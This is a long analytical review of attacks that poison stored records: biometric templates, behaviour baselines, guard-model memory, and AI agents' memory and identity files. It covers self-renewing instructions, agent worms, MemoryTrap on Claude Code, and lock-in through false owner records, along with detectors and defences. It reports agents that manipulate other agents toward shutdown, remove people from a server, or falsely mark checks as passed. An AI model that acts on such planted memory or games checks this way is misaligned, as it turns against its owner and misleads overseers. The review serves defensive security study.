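Template update can replace a profile a little at a time. In the one-scale example, an attacker who imitates the user just well enough to pass gives readings at the edge of the accepted range, 3 above the current centre. If each accepted reading moves the centre a tenth of the way towards that reading, each of the attacker's readings moves it by 0.3. If nobody else uses the system, 20 readings move the centre from 0 to 6.

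| Attacker's readings | Centre | User accepted | Attacker accepted without imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 99.7% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 93.3% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 3 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 15 | 4.5 | 6.7% | 93.3% |
| 20 | 6 | 0.1% | 99.7% |

Most of the change happens in the middle of the attack. After five readings, the user fails about once in 15 attempts, which she could put down to chance, but after ten she fails half the time.

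### When the user is active too

The user normally keeps using the system during the attack, and her accepted readings pull the centre back towards 0. Let ν be the attacker's share of all readings. The average movement per reading is then

[3ν − (1 − ν) · g(c)] / 10

where g(c) is the average pull of one of her readings, counting a rejected reading as no pull at all:

g(c) = E[(c − u) · 1(|u − c| ≤ 3)]

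Here u is her reading, and the second factor is 1 if the system accepts it and 0 if not.

As the centre moves away from her, each accepted reading pulls harder, but the system accepts fewer readings. Her average pull is 0.92 when the centre is at 1, peaks at about 1.45 when the centre is near 2.1, and falls to 0.39 by the time the centre reaches 4.

The attacker wins on average if his push on the centre exceeds the rightful user's strongest pull. The two are equal when 3ν = 1.45(1 − ν), so the attacker's share, ν, is about 0.33. If his share is smaller, the centre tends to settle where push and pull balance.

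| Attacker's share of readings | Where the centre settles | User accepted | Attacker accepted without imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.8 | 98.6% | 1.4% |
| 30% | 1.5 | 92.9% | 7.1% |
| 40% | Doesn't settle; reaches 6 after about 90 readings | 0.1% | 99.7% |

At 40%, rejections change the outcome. If all the user's readings counted, even the rejected ones, the centre would stop at 2 and the system would still accept her 84% of the time. Because the system ignores the readings it rejects, she loses influence over her profile as it drifts away from her.

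The threshold of about a third is specific to this example. The calculation tracks average movement and ignores chance. With a 30% share, a run of attacker readings could move the centre past about 2.7, where the user's readings pull too weakly to bring it back. An attacker slightly below the threshold may therefore still succeed if he keeps trying. The example also assumes that the attacker always knows where the edge is, which favours him, and that the user doesn't try again after a rejection. Real profiles have many dimensions, and some systems update only after a PIN or password.

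### What limits the drift

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) describes the general form of this attack. It studies software that protects a web server by comparing each incoming request with the average of earlier ones. The attacker wants the software to accept a hostile request, and any rejection of ordinary visitors is a side effect.

They measure displacement D in multiples of the acceptance radius r. If the system gives each new reading a fixed weight of 1/n and the attacker sends everything, then after i readings

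D = i/n

In the example above, the displacement is 20/10, or two radii, which is a distance of 6. If the system keeps every reading, the displacement is at most ln(1 + i/n) radii, so moving the centre of a profile built on ten readings by two radii takes at least 64 new ones. For systems that discard old readings, Kloft and Laskov tried different rules for which one to drop, including the one most similar to the new arrival, and the attacker still made steady progress against all of them.

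An attacker who controls only a share ν of the traffic faces a much tighter limit. On average, the displacement never exceeds

ν/(1 − ν)

however long he continues. With 5% of the traffic he can move the centre by about 0.05 radii. The proof assumes that the system always accepts normal requests, which Kloft and Laskov call a "rather artificial assumption". It is the same assumption that would have stopped the centre at 2 in the 40% case.

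They therefore add a cap α on the false alarm rate. If the system rejects more than that share of normal requests, it reloads a safe earlier state and temporarily stops updating. The limit becomes

(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

For an attacker with 5% of the traffic and a false-alarm cap of 0.5%, this is about 0.058 radii, close to the limit without rejections. Stopping updates when false alarms rise works because it preserves the normal users' pull on the centre. In the one-scale example, a cap of 1% would stop the updates once the centre passed about 0.7. At that point, the attacker could get in without imitation only about 1% of the time.

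However, the system has to be able to measure the false alarm rate. If only the attacker is using it, there are no wrongly rejected users to count. Kloft and Laskov avoided this problem in their experiments by testing each new centre against a reserved set of normal requests. They also suggest collecting new data for about a day before applying it, so that the estimate is reliable. A busy web server receives enough requests in that time, but a single person might need weeks to supply the several hundred readings needed to distinguish a 1% false alarm rate from the usual 0.3%.

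The team tested the theory on 2,950 real web requests and 20 classes of attack. When the attacker controlled all the traffic, he had to replace at most 35% of the stored requests before the system accepted his hostile one. When he shared the traffic with ordinary visitors, the formula predicted he would need 5.5% to 15.2% of it, depending on the attack. In a simulation of one attack with a predicted threshold of 15.2%, the attacker failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%. These shares are lower than the one-third in the one-scale example because the hostile requests started outside the accepted range by less than a fifth of its radius.

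Kloft and Laskov argue that sending 5% or more of the traffic to a popular website could be too expensive for a criminal, but this argument doesn't apply to one person's account. The owner may log in ten times a day, while a script using her stolen password can produce hundreds of events. If the monitor gives every event equal weight, the attacker could easily supply more than a third of them.

### Causing false alarms on purpose

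Some attackers aim to cause false alarms. *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) describes an attack on systems that generate their own filters against computer worms. These systems look for patterns in suspicious traffic and block anything that contains them. In an allergy attack, the attacker gets the system to learn a pattern that also occurs in normal traffic, so the filter blocks legitimate users.

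*Advanced Allergy Attacks* (2007), by the same two researchers, describes two attacks that work even when each new filter is first tested on a collection of normal traffic. In experiments with the filter generators Polygraph and Hamsa, the attacks blocked between 10% and 100% of requests to the websites of CNN, Amazon and Google. The collection is only a sample, so it may lack legitimate requests that the new filter would block. A record of a user's past behaviour has the same weakness, because it can't include things she has every right to do but hasn't done yet.

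Attackers can also induce false alarms in language models that screen requests. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) attacked Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe. Many programs insert the user's text into a saved template before sending it. Adding a string of about 30 characters to that template made Llama Guard 3 block more than 97% of safe requests. The string contained no obviously harmful instruction, so a person reading the template might not see why the requests were failing.

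In that version, the attacker needs the screening model's parameters to find the string, which he can get because Llama Guard is publicly available. He also needs to change the template, either by breaking into the user's software or by tricking her into installing a malicious copy. The template is a persistent store because the program reads it again in every session. But the string makes the combined text look unsafe whoever wrote it, without stating anything false about the user, so the result doesn't show how a monitor would react to a false identity record.

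### Poisoned behaviour baselines

Companies use behaviour monitoring to detect stolen accounts. The software learns a baseline of what each person normally does and flags departures from it. A stolen account produces the mixed readings described above because the thief and the real user are often active at the same time. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Attacker Activity in Compromised Enterprise Accounts* (2020) separated their activity by building a history of each user's usual login locations and browsers, then attributing logins that didn't fit to the attacker. The study doesn't guarantee that this works against an attacker who tries to avoid detection. If the thief is already active while the software builds the history, the thief's location may become part of it.

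A 2026 study of security logs, *From Noise to Signal*, describes a related weakness in statistical baselines such as those in the monitoring tools Wazuh and OpenSearch. These baselines detect sudden changes well, but may lose sensitivity when unusual behaviour continues, because it gradually becomes part of the baseline. This point comes from the study's review of earlier work, not from a poisoning experiment. It explains only how the intruder comes to look normal. The user will still look normal too, unless the baseline forgets her old behaviour or gives it too little weight.

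No published experiment seems to have poisoned a person's behaviour baseline and then measured how often the monitor flagged that person. The nearest evidence comes from the face and fingerprint attacks and from Kloft and Laskov's work on web requests, so the number of readings and the share of activity an attacker would need are unknown.

An attacker might also change who the monitor thinks a device belongs to. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested security monitoring in a simulated company with 200 staff. The software uses a device inventory to link each laptop to its owner, so a warning about the laptop also raises the owner's risk score. A new warning with weight w changes the score R to

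R′ = 1 − (1 − R)(1 − w)

Suppose an attacker gets his laptop listed under an employee's name. Two warnings about the laptop, each with a weight of 0.5, would raise her score from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75, above the 0.7 at which the system alerts an analyst. She would come under suspicion for what his laptop did, even though her baseline was accurate. The score halves every six hours, so the warnings would have to come close together.

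Canale tested the effect of a missing inventory, but not of a false one. Without the inventory, the software treated a person and her device as unrelated and raised 64% more false alarms, which shows how heavily its conclusions depend on the records that link people to devices.

### When the owner tries to correct her agent

A personal agent's store can contain several of these references in plain text. Suppose an attacker edits USER.md to list his email address as the owner's, and adds a note that someone has been impersonating her from her old address. She then notices that her agent has uploaded files to a strange location, and writes from her real address to tell it to stop and to delete the attacker's address. Her correction looks like an attack because her address doesn't match the record, she is asking the agent to change a trusted contact, and her message fits the impersonation described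 in the note.

Ash at first refused the impostor because the user ID didn't match its owner's. If the owner record were false, the same sensible check could lead Ash to refuse its real owner.

Some evidence that agents reason this way comes from *ClawSafety* (2026), which tested whether emails could manipulate an agent. In one test, the team treasurer, the most trusted sender, emailed a request to change some settings. The agent compared the email with five local records. The records agreed with one another but not with the email, so the agent flagged the request as likely business email compromise, a fraud in which a criminal uses or imitates a colleague's account. In a later attempt, the researchers planted a file containing the values they wanted and sent an email that referred to it. The agent noticed that the file disagreed with the other records and rejected it.

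The agent was right both times, since the emails were attacks. But its method relies on most of the records being correct. If an attacker's address had spread through the owner's profile, the contact list and several session summaries, the genuine address in her email would be the one that didn't match. In these tests, the agent also rejected unknown email addresses whatever the message said, which could lead it to reject the real owner if an attacker had removed her address from the records.

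An agent may have other ways to recognise its owner. If she writes through an account that the software has authenticated, the agent may give her messages more weight than a line in USER.md. She can still edit the file herself. Ash still obeyed its real owner, but nobody had planted a note telling it to distrust him. How readily a poisoned agent obeys its owner probably depends on how she contacts it, but the experiments described so far haven't measured this.

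### Language models as monitors

Security researchers have begun to build monitors in which a language model reads stored baselines. In *ProvAgent* (2026), a model investigates alerts about processes and other activity on a computer by comparing each suspicious item with retrieved examples of normal behaviour. The model's instructions label these examples "trustworthy context", and *ProvAgent* assumes that no attacks occurred while the system was learning normal behaviour. The instructions also include a warning that a difference alone doesn't prove anything is wrong, which might prevent some false alarms.

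*Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (2026) describes a similar investigator that searches a database of normal interactions for those relevant to the current evidence. The investigator also uses rules about dangerous behaviour, drawn from outside reports on known threats. Corrupting the database would not change those rules, so some of the investigator's conclusions would have a second source. Both systems judge activity on computers, not whether a person is who she claims to be.

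Text alone can change a language model's verdict on a security alert. In Canale's simulation, an attacker wrote cover stories into fields he legitimately controlled, such as the command line of his own program. In one, he claimed that the site's engineers had authorised the program for an urgent repair. A small Gemini model dismissed 19 of 46 attacks without any cover story. With cover stories added, it dismissed 22% of the remaining attacks at the first attempt and 56% within eight. A larger Gemini model was less susceptible, dismissing 17% of the remaining attacks after one attempt and no others within four. Because these stories were used to make an attacker look innocent, the results don't show whether a planted story could make an innocent user look guilty as reliably.

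The closest thing to a test of that is an experiment that poisoned a guard model's own memory. *Membrane* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces the guard, which decides whether to pass a request to another model. Each entry in its memory describes an attack and the harmless requests that resemble it. The guard retrieves entries similar to a new request and uses them to classify it as safe or unsafe. Poisoning the memory through the guard's normal learning process raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 10.8% to 15.4%. Writing poisoned entries directly into the memory raised it to 32.1%.

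Choi and colleagues describe the guard as stable under poisoning because the attack success rate changed by less than one percentage point. That is the right measure of whether harmful requests get through. But refusals nearly tripled with direct writes, which matters more to a user with a legitimate request.

Other guards with memory may be more prone to this error. The Membrane team compared its guard on agent tasks with others that store descriptions of attacks but no matching examples of what to allow. Even without poisoning, those guards refused between 28% and 53% of harmless requests, compared with 7% to 14% for Membrane. Storing only attacks seems to make a guard refuse harmless requests that resemble them. An agent's notes about impostors could similarly lead it to refuse its real owner if they don't also record how to recognise the owner.

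Membrane's memory contains no identity records, and no one seems to have published a test in which a false entry about a user is planted and a language-model monitor is then checked to see whether it flags that user. The claim that changing an owner's record can lead a system to reject the owner is therefore inferred from separate findings: attackers can get false entries into agents' stores, some monitors rely on stored baselines, and a poisoned memory can make a guard refuse more harmless requests. The rate for the whole chain is unknown and could be much lower than the rates for its parts.

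### Monitors that share a false record

Adding a second monitor may not help the owner if it reads the same store as the first. Suppose each monitor wrongly flags her 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, both flag her in only 0.25% of cases, so requiring both to agree protects her well. Now suppose both read a false note that raises each monitor's error rate to 90%. Both will then flag her in at least 80% of cases, and an analyst who sees two alarms may take them as confirmation that she is the intruder.

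Using a different language model for the second monitor would make some of the two monitors' errors more independent, but both would still rely on the same false note. A human reviewer who opens the agent's notes after an alarm can be misled in the same way, because the note appears to explain the alarm. For a monitor to provide an independent check, it needs evidence that the attacker couldn't change through the store, such as the login service's records.

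In Canale's simulation, the software that scores risk and the language model that reviews its alerts both rely on the same identity tables. The software uses them to decide whom a warning concerns, and the model reads them for context. When Canale withheld the tables from the small Gemini model, the share of attacks that survived its review fell from 30% to 21%. A false line in the tables could mislead both the scoring software and the model that is supposed to catch its mistakes.

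Agents can also share a false assumption without sharing a file. In another case from *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al.), two agents received a claim that their owner's accounts had been stolen. They rejected the claim after sending a question to one of those accounts, and each reinforced the other's confidence in the answer. If a thief had controlled that account, the answer would have come from the thief.

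## Why can a poisoned store keep an attacker in control?

A system that checks people against a false record will keep making the same mistake until someone corrects the record. Some false entries just stay in the store, but others are harder to correct because they cause the system to write them again, copy them elsewhere, or refuse the rightful user's correction.

| Degree | What the poison does | If the user tries to delete the original entry |
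|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Stays in the store and affects later sessions | The effect ends |
| Renewal | Causes the agent or another program to write the entry again | The entry comes back |
| Spread | Puts copies in other entries, projects or agents | The copies keep working |
| Blocked correction | Makes the system reject the user's attempt to remove it | The system refuses, so she needs another way in |

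Lock-in occurs when the poisoned store renews the attacker's control or blocks the steps that would end it. Persistence alone is not lock-in, however long it lasts. If the poison spreads, the copies can cause lock-in by restoring it after a clean-up.

Most of the attacks on agents described so far showed persistence, which can cause trouble by itself. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026), an attack got instructions from outside material into memory in 73.7% of attempts on OpenClaw and 66.9% of attempts on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A defensive prompt aimed at this attack greatly reduced the writes but gave little protection against instructions already in memory.

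### An entry that gets itself rewritten

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Zombie Agents*, designed an attack to survive an agent's ordinary forgetting. Their attacker can only publish web pages that the agent may read. One type of agent they tested has a sliding-window memory, which keeps the most recent material up to a fixed length L:

M′ = Truncate(M ⊕ C, L)

Here M is the old memory, C is the latest session, and ⊕ joins the two. An ordinary injected instruction moves towards the old end of the window and eventually drops out. The zombie instruction tells the agent to revisit the attacker's page before it acts, and each visit adds a new copy of the instruction at the recent end of the window.

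An attacker can keep control even if the agent doesn't obey every time. Suppose the window holds five rounds of activity and the agent has a 50% chance of revisiting the page in each round. The instruction drops out only after five rounds in a row without a visit, and the chance of that in any given five rounds is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

The team tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash. Three baited tasks led each agent to the hostile page, and 20 unrelated tasks followed. Ordinary injections disappeared once the window had filled, but the zombie instruction remained in every round. This shows renewal only against automatic forgetting, because no owner tried to remove the text. The attack also relies on the attacker's page, so blocking that address should stop the renewal.

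The evidence is weaker for agents that search a large memory. To make many different searches return the instruction, the attacker embeds it in sentences about many subjects. In a database of 3,000 entries, the attack left about 240 copies, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections. When the agent retrieved 50 entries, about 23 were malicious. But the agents had first gone through 300 baited tasks, more than one for each copy, so repeated exposure could explain all the copies even if none had produced another. Yang and colleagues attribute the danger to a single exposure, which this test didn't measure.

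Rewriting memories also weakened the attack. It succeeded about 77% of the time when the agent kept its raw history, about 12% when the agent stored reflections on its work, and 3% to 15% when the agent stored refined lessons.

### A shortcut that counts as a success

An entry can also be renewed without telling the agent to copy anything. Many agents save the tasks they complete successfully and imitate them later. If q is a request and R is the agent's record of how it handled it, the update after a success is

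M ← M ∪ {(q, R)}

In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) exploited this habit in a data-analysis agent running on GPT-4o. The attacker supplies a documentation file containing code, and when the agent runs it, the code builds a memory store of 100 harmless records and 10 poisoned ones. The poisoned records carry labels like "validated" and "safe" but recommend unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping a data check and marking it as passed.

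The agent searches this store both by keywords and by meaning, and combines the top three results of each search. For 12 ordinary requests, it retrieved 48 records, and 23 of them (47.9%) were poisoned. Poisoned records made up 9% of the store, so the agent retrieved them about five times as often as it would have by picking records at random.

That result shows that the poisoned records stayed in the store and were retrieved. Srivastava and He didn't report how often the agent followed the shortcuts or saved new records based on them. Their attack also works only if the attacker knows which files the agent will read and the agent runs code it finds in documentation.

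An agent that skips the check finishes the task without an error, so under the update rule the system may count the task as a success and save it. The new record would then contain the shortcut and appear to confirm that it works. A shortcut that marks checks as passed is especially likely to be saved, because it falsifies the evidence of success.

Suppose half of an agent's tasks retrieve a poisoned record, the agent follows half of those records, and the system saves 90% of the results. Each task then adds 0.225 poisoned records on average, so 40 tasks add about nine. Deleting the original ten poisoned records leaves those nine in place.

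Studies of agents that were not under attack support this mechanism. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that storing a driving agent's faulty runs caused errors in later tasks, and that the agent did worse than a version whose memory held only correct runs. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a cycle in which an agent derives a faulty rule from experience, acts on it, and then derives the rule again from the records of those actions. The error can therefore outlast the original entry.

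Attackers have used this process to create skills. In *SkillPoison* (2026), the attacker supplies successful experiences that share a harmful step, and the agent's own software turns them into a skill. *SkillJack* (2026) found that this conversion also hides the attack. A language model judge flagged 98.5% of the raw records as suspicious but only 11.4% of the skills made from them.

### Control from outside the store

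An attacker may use the agent to set up a program that repeatedly poisons the store. Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* (2026) demonstrated this on an OpenClaw agent running on an employee's Windows computer. Hidden instructions in a document caused the agent to add a chat channel controlled by the attacker. The attacker then used that channel to get the agent to create a scheduled task. Every two minutes, the task updated SOUL.md, the file that describes the agent's character, with instructions to fetch further orders from the attacker's server.

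Closing the added chat channel wouldn't end the attacker's influence. If the owner also deleted the new lines from SOUL.md, the task would put them back within two minutes. This is clearly renewal, but the task belongs to the operating system, not the agent's memory. To stop it, the owner would have to find and remove the task.

Zenity Labs describe a single demonstration and give no success rates. They also show the attacker installing ordinary remote-control software on the computer, after which he no longer needs a poisoned store to keep his access.

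An attacker can also keep directing an agent by storing a link in its memory and then changing the linked content. In Case 10 of *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher persuaded the agent Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file, but the researcher could still edit the document.

The researcher then added "holidays" with special rules. On one, the "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash was supposed to get other agents to shut down, and it sent another agent a manipulative email to try to do this. The researcher also added a list of banned members. When asked to enforce it, Ash removed people from the server, including members of the research team.

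The entry in Ash's memory never had to change, so an owner who compared the memory file with last week's copy would find no difference. She would have to open the link and know what the document used to contain. But deleting the link or taking down the document would stop the attacker from sending new orders this way.

In Case 10, an outsider could redirect a persistent entry at will. The attack wasn't fully automatic, since the researcher reminded Ash to check the constitution before it acted on the holidays. The link also spread when Ash shared it with another agent, Jarvis, without being told to, but Shapira and colleagues don't report that Jarvis obeyed the document.

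### Every project on one machine

Researchers at Cisco found a way to poison Claude Code's memory across all of a user's projects. They called it MemoryTrap, according to a post by OWASP. In the version Cisco tested, Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of its memory files into the system prompt, where the model treated them as high-authority instructions.

The attack starts when a user asks Claude Code to set up a software project from an untrusted source. Claude offers to install the packages the project needs, and the user agrees. A script in one of the packages then runs with the user's permissions. It overwrites the memory file of every project on the computer and changes a global setting so that attacker-controlled text reaches the model before each prompt. It also alters the user's command-line settings so that Claude Code's automatic memory switches back on at every launch, even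 if the user has turned it off.

The researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin every answer with a certain phrase, and Claude followed it each time. They then planted bad security advice. When they asked where to store a secret key, Claude recommended putting it directly in the source code, where anyone with access to the code could read it.

In the demonstration, the poisoning survived restarts and spread to every project on one machine. The user's switching off memory had no lasting effect. However, the attack did not make Claude mistake the user for someone else, and she could still repair the files and settings by hand.

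Anthropic responded in version 2.1.50 by removing user memories from the system prompt, which took away much of the memories' authority. Cisco doesn't say that the update also cleans files and settings that an attacker has already changed. Anthropic told the researchers that it treats the user of the machine and any script running under her account as fully trusted, and that users are responsible for checking the software they install.

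Idan Habler of Cisco warns in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* that one poisoned memory can reach other users and subagents (agents that carry out parts of a task for a main agent). That may well happen where they share a memory, but the disclosure demonstrated spread only between one user's projects.

### Identity files that copy themselves

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied text that persuades an agent to save it and pass it on. In one set of experiments, an infected agent exchanged messages with a clean one. Both then lost their conversation and started the next session with only their files. The agents had a memory file and a SOUL.md like OpenClaw's, which the system loads into every prompt. If the clean agent had saved the text and the directions for spreading it, the team paired that agent with another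 clean one, and so on along a chain.

To find text that spread well, the team had a language model write variations, tested them on short chains, and kept the best. Four of the resulting texts also contained instructions for other actions, such as saving an advertisement, deleting files, or running an unknown installation script. All four spread through chains of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agents. The successful texts contained instructions to copy them exactly. When agents retold a message in their own words, its content tended to change or fade after several steps.

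Where an agent saved the text made a large difference.

| Where the infected agent kept the text | Share of infected agents | Infected the next agent | Failed because the sender didn't pass it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | 88% | 55% | 23% |
| Other files | 12% | 17% | 68% |

Agents that had saved the text in another file often overlooked or dismissed the directions. The team's rule of thumb is that an infection with a success rate of p grows if each infected agent meets more than 1/p others. That threshold is about two agents for text in SOUL.md and about six for text in other files.

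These experiments show that infection can spread between agents, but Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the present risk limited. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune and Gemini 3.1 Pro was highly resistant, although GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Haiku. A short warning about self-spreading ideas in SOUL.md stopped infection almost completely, and some of the warned agents persuaded infected ones to clean their files. The method also failed on a local imitation of Moltbook, a social network for agents. On the real Moltbook, the team found attempts to spread such ideas, but none were very successful.

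Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, attacked the full OpenClaw software on a private network. Their worm makes two changes to AGENTS.md, the agent's file of operating rules. One makes the agent run the attacker's instructions whenever a session starts, and the other makes it send the worm to others during ordinary conversations. The worm can arrive through a web page, a message or a downloadable skill.

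The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials across five models, and in 82% of those that used a poisoned skill. It passed through as many as five agents in a row. Chains of text messages tended to break because the models garbled the worm as they repeated it. OpenClaw's sandbox, which isolates what the agent runs from the rest of the computer, stopped the attack completely. However, Zhang and colleagues found that none of the public configurations they examined had enabled the controls that would break the cycle.

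If an owner removes the worm from her agent but the agents it talks to are still infected, one of them may reinfect it. To prevent this, she would have to disconnect or protect her agent before cleaning it, or get the other owners to clean theirs too.

### When a correction needs the attacker's approval

An attacker can also change the records the system uses to decide whose corrections to accept. Suppose an agent's store lists its owner, a recovery contact for confirming her identity, and who must approve changes to trusted entries. An attacker who controls all three records can obstruct each of the usual remedies.

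| What the owner tries | What the attacker has changed | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| She orders the agent to stop | The owner record lists his account | Treats her as a stranger |
| She asks for a code to prove who she is | The recovery contact is his address | Sends the code to him |
| She asks it to restore the old record | The approval rule requires the recorded owner's consent | Asks him for permission |
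| She appeals to a reviewer | The notes describe her as an impostor | Shows the reviewer a false history |

The approval rule keeps the attacker in control because the system accepts a change to the record only if the person listed as owner approves it. This protects the real owner while she is listed, but once a false change lists the attacker instead, no later change is valid without his consent. She can't regain control by following the system's rules, so she needs some authority that doesn't depend on the record, such as the password to the computer.

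How firmly this lock-in holds depends on what enforces the rule. If the rule is only a sentence in AGENTS.md, the model may ignore it when the owner writes from an account she has always used. If the software enforces the rule and reads the owner's name from a record that the agent can edit, she can't get past it by persuading the model. Keeping the owner's name in a separate configuration that the agent can't change would prevent this form of lock-in.

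This sequence is an inference, and none of the demonstrations described here shows an attacker taking over an agent's recovery contact. The closest case is the impostor's takeover of Ash, but the researchers don't report the real owner trying to reverse it through Ash.

*Mind Viruses* hints at how infected agents might treat opposition. In some runs with harmful ideologies, infected Gemini 3 Flash agents planned to isolate agents that hadn't joined them. One called another agent a "Hostile Artifact" and described its contributions to the shared code as attacks. The infected agents were dealing with fellow agents, though, and might have behaved differently towards an owner.

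A behaviour profile that ignores rejected readings can block correction even if there is no approval rule. However, an attacker may prefer to leave the user's access working.

### Can't the owner just delete the store?

Someone who runs an agent on her own computer can stop it, open its files and delete them. Her access comes from the operating system, so she keeps it even if the agent's memory lists someone else as its owner. This is a good reason to doubt many claims of permanent control. Srivastava and He describe their attack as lasting until someone purges or replaces the memory.

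Experiments confirm that deleting a known entry often works. In *MemPoison*, Wang and colleagues removed the poisoned entry from the store and reran the retrieval and the request. More than 90% of the poisoned answers returned to normal. But the researchers knew which entry to remove. An owner has to notice that something is wrong and find the cause, which is harder if the agent still does its ordinary work well.

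A defender may also have to find what the system made from the poisoned entry. In the *SkillJack* experiments, 80% of the triggers still worked after researchers deleted the poisoned records that had produced the skills. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, calls such leftovers persistent descendants and argues that a repair has to trace everything derived from the original. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) adds that contamination can return from summaries, search indexes and copies.

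Ordinary memories can also return after deletion. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026) tested deletion in a personal-agent system called Willow. The test removed a single memory but left the material it came from, and the memory reappeared after the system had been idle for 11 minutes. Willow also has a more thorough way to forget a person, which clears summaries and cancels background work, so deleting only the visible entry would be the wrong choice for a user who wants the memory gone.

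*AfterDeleteBench* (2026) found that agents could often rebuild deleted information if all its parts survived elsewhere and the rule for combining them was available. In the cases tested, they never rebuilt it when one part was missing, though the surviving parts were still exposed. The tests used artificial strings, so they don't show how often an agent would reconstruct a false belief about its owner.

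Removing poison can also delete harmless memories. *MemSecBench* (2026) asked agents to repair their memory after a successful attack. The repair removed the poison in 86.3% of cases but preserved the harmless memories in only 62.5%. *memorywire* (2026) tested recovery from 30 poisoned entries and found that the hardest to fix were hostile instructions embedded in a genuine memory from a trusted source. No automatic method could remove these instructions without also destroying the genuine fact. The owner can instead wipe the whole store, but the agent then loses everything it has learned.

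Wiping the store may not be enough, because Zenity's scheduled task and Cisco's altered settings were outside the agent's memory files. The computer's owner can remove those too, but only if she knows they exist.

Backups help only if they are older than the attack. Suppose a firm keeps nightly backups for 30 days, and a false owner record enters the store on 1 March. If the firm discovers it on 15 April, every backup it still has contains the false record, and restoring one would bring back the attacker's access. Even if the firm had kept a clean copy from February, restoring it would lose six weeks of genuine changes.

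The objection is weakest for people who don't control the machine. A customer of a hosted assistant can delete the memories that the provider shows her, but she can't inspect its internal summaries or restore its database. An employee may depend on an administrator in the same way. Both must ask someone else to make the repair, and that person will want to verify the request. If the support desk checks the customer's identity against the poisoned record, it will reject her and accept the attacker.

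## What stops a false write, and at what cost?

Removing a false entry takes time, and the owner may need help from someone who doubts her identity. Developers would rather keep the entry out of the store, or at least stop the agent from acting on it. They can run checks when the agent reads material, when it saves an entry, while the entry is in the store, when the agent retrieves it, and before the agent acts. Stricter checks stop more attacks, but they can also block true entries and legitimate requests.

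### Scanning what the agent reads

Prompt injection and memory poisoning arrive in the same kinds of document, so a prompt-injection detector might catch both. Dash and colleagues tested four detectors on attacks from MPBench and on harmless text. PromptArmor had the best overall balance. It asks a language model, in this case one with 70 billion parameters, whether a text contains an injection. The team also retrained or adapted three of the detectors for memory poisoning.

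| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless texts flagged | Caught, with explicit signal | Caught, without explicit signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 0.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 53.33% | 28.86% | 10.74% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 45.00% | 68.33% | 28.34% |
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1.00% | 84.44% | 42.50% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67% | 5.33% | 48.33% | 46.66% |
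| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00% | 8.67% | 72.78% | 43.33% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60% | 2.67% | 74.45% | 42.34% |

An explicit signal is wording that reveals the attack, such as a command to remember something or the same claim repeated many times. A plain false fact or a fake record of a past task has no such wording. PromptArmor's overall rate depends on how many of the attacks have explicit signals, and the figures imply that about 60% of those in the test did. An attacker who avoids such signals faces only the lower rate of 42.50%.

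Suppose an agent reads 10,000 documents, of which ten are hostile. PromptArmor would catch about seven of the ten. Even with a 1% false alarm rate, it would also flag about 100 harmless documents, so only one alarm in 16 would be real.

Retraining helped somewhat in Dash and colleagues' tests, though they conclude that it brought no meaningful improvement. It cut CommandSans's false alarms from 45% to under 9% and more than doubled PIGuard's detection of attacks without signals, but all three retrained or adapted detectors still missed more than half of those attacks.

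A plausible false fact is hard to detect because nothing in its wording shows that it is false. For example, when a supplier changes banks, it emails its customers a new account number, and a fraudster can send the same email with a different number. A detector can't tell which number is right without a second record to check it against. When detectors do catch false facts like this, they probably rely on incidental clues, such as an odd web address.

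*When Agents Remember Too Much* shows how much detection can depend on an attack's wording. Its attack, GhostWriter, sends an agent an email or calendar invitation written in either a directive or a descriptive style. In one example, the directive version orders the agent to copy an outside address on all correspondence with a client. The descriptive version introduces the person at that address as a new colleague who handles records, and politely asks the reader to include her. PromptArmor, this time running on a small GPT model, caught 85% of the directive texts but only 6% of the descriptive ones. DataFilter caught no texts in either style.

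Pulipaka and colleagues had more success against their own sleeper attack, in which the document does contain instructions designed to make the assistant save a memory. They had a language model look for the hostile passage and remove it before the assistant read the document. The best model scored above 0.96 for locating the passage. They also trained probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activations instead of the text. With only 125 training documents, the probes ranked a poisoned document above a clean one more than 95% of the time.

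Probes need access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial assistant don't have. A probe trained on one model did no better than chance on another until researchers mathematically aligned the two models' activations. The documents in these tests contained instructions, so the results may not carry over to plain false statements.

### Telling the model what not to save

A developer can also instruct the model not to save memories from outside documents. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a plain instruction in the system prompt and an optimised one, which an automatic method called GEPA repeatedly rewrote to withstand attacks. They also put markers around outside text, with a strict reminder not to form memories from anything inside them, and tested these markers with and without the plain instruction. They then adapted the attack to each defended prompt.

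The table gives write rates for behavioural memories when the model saves its own memories. The second figure in each pair is for the adapted attack.

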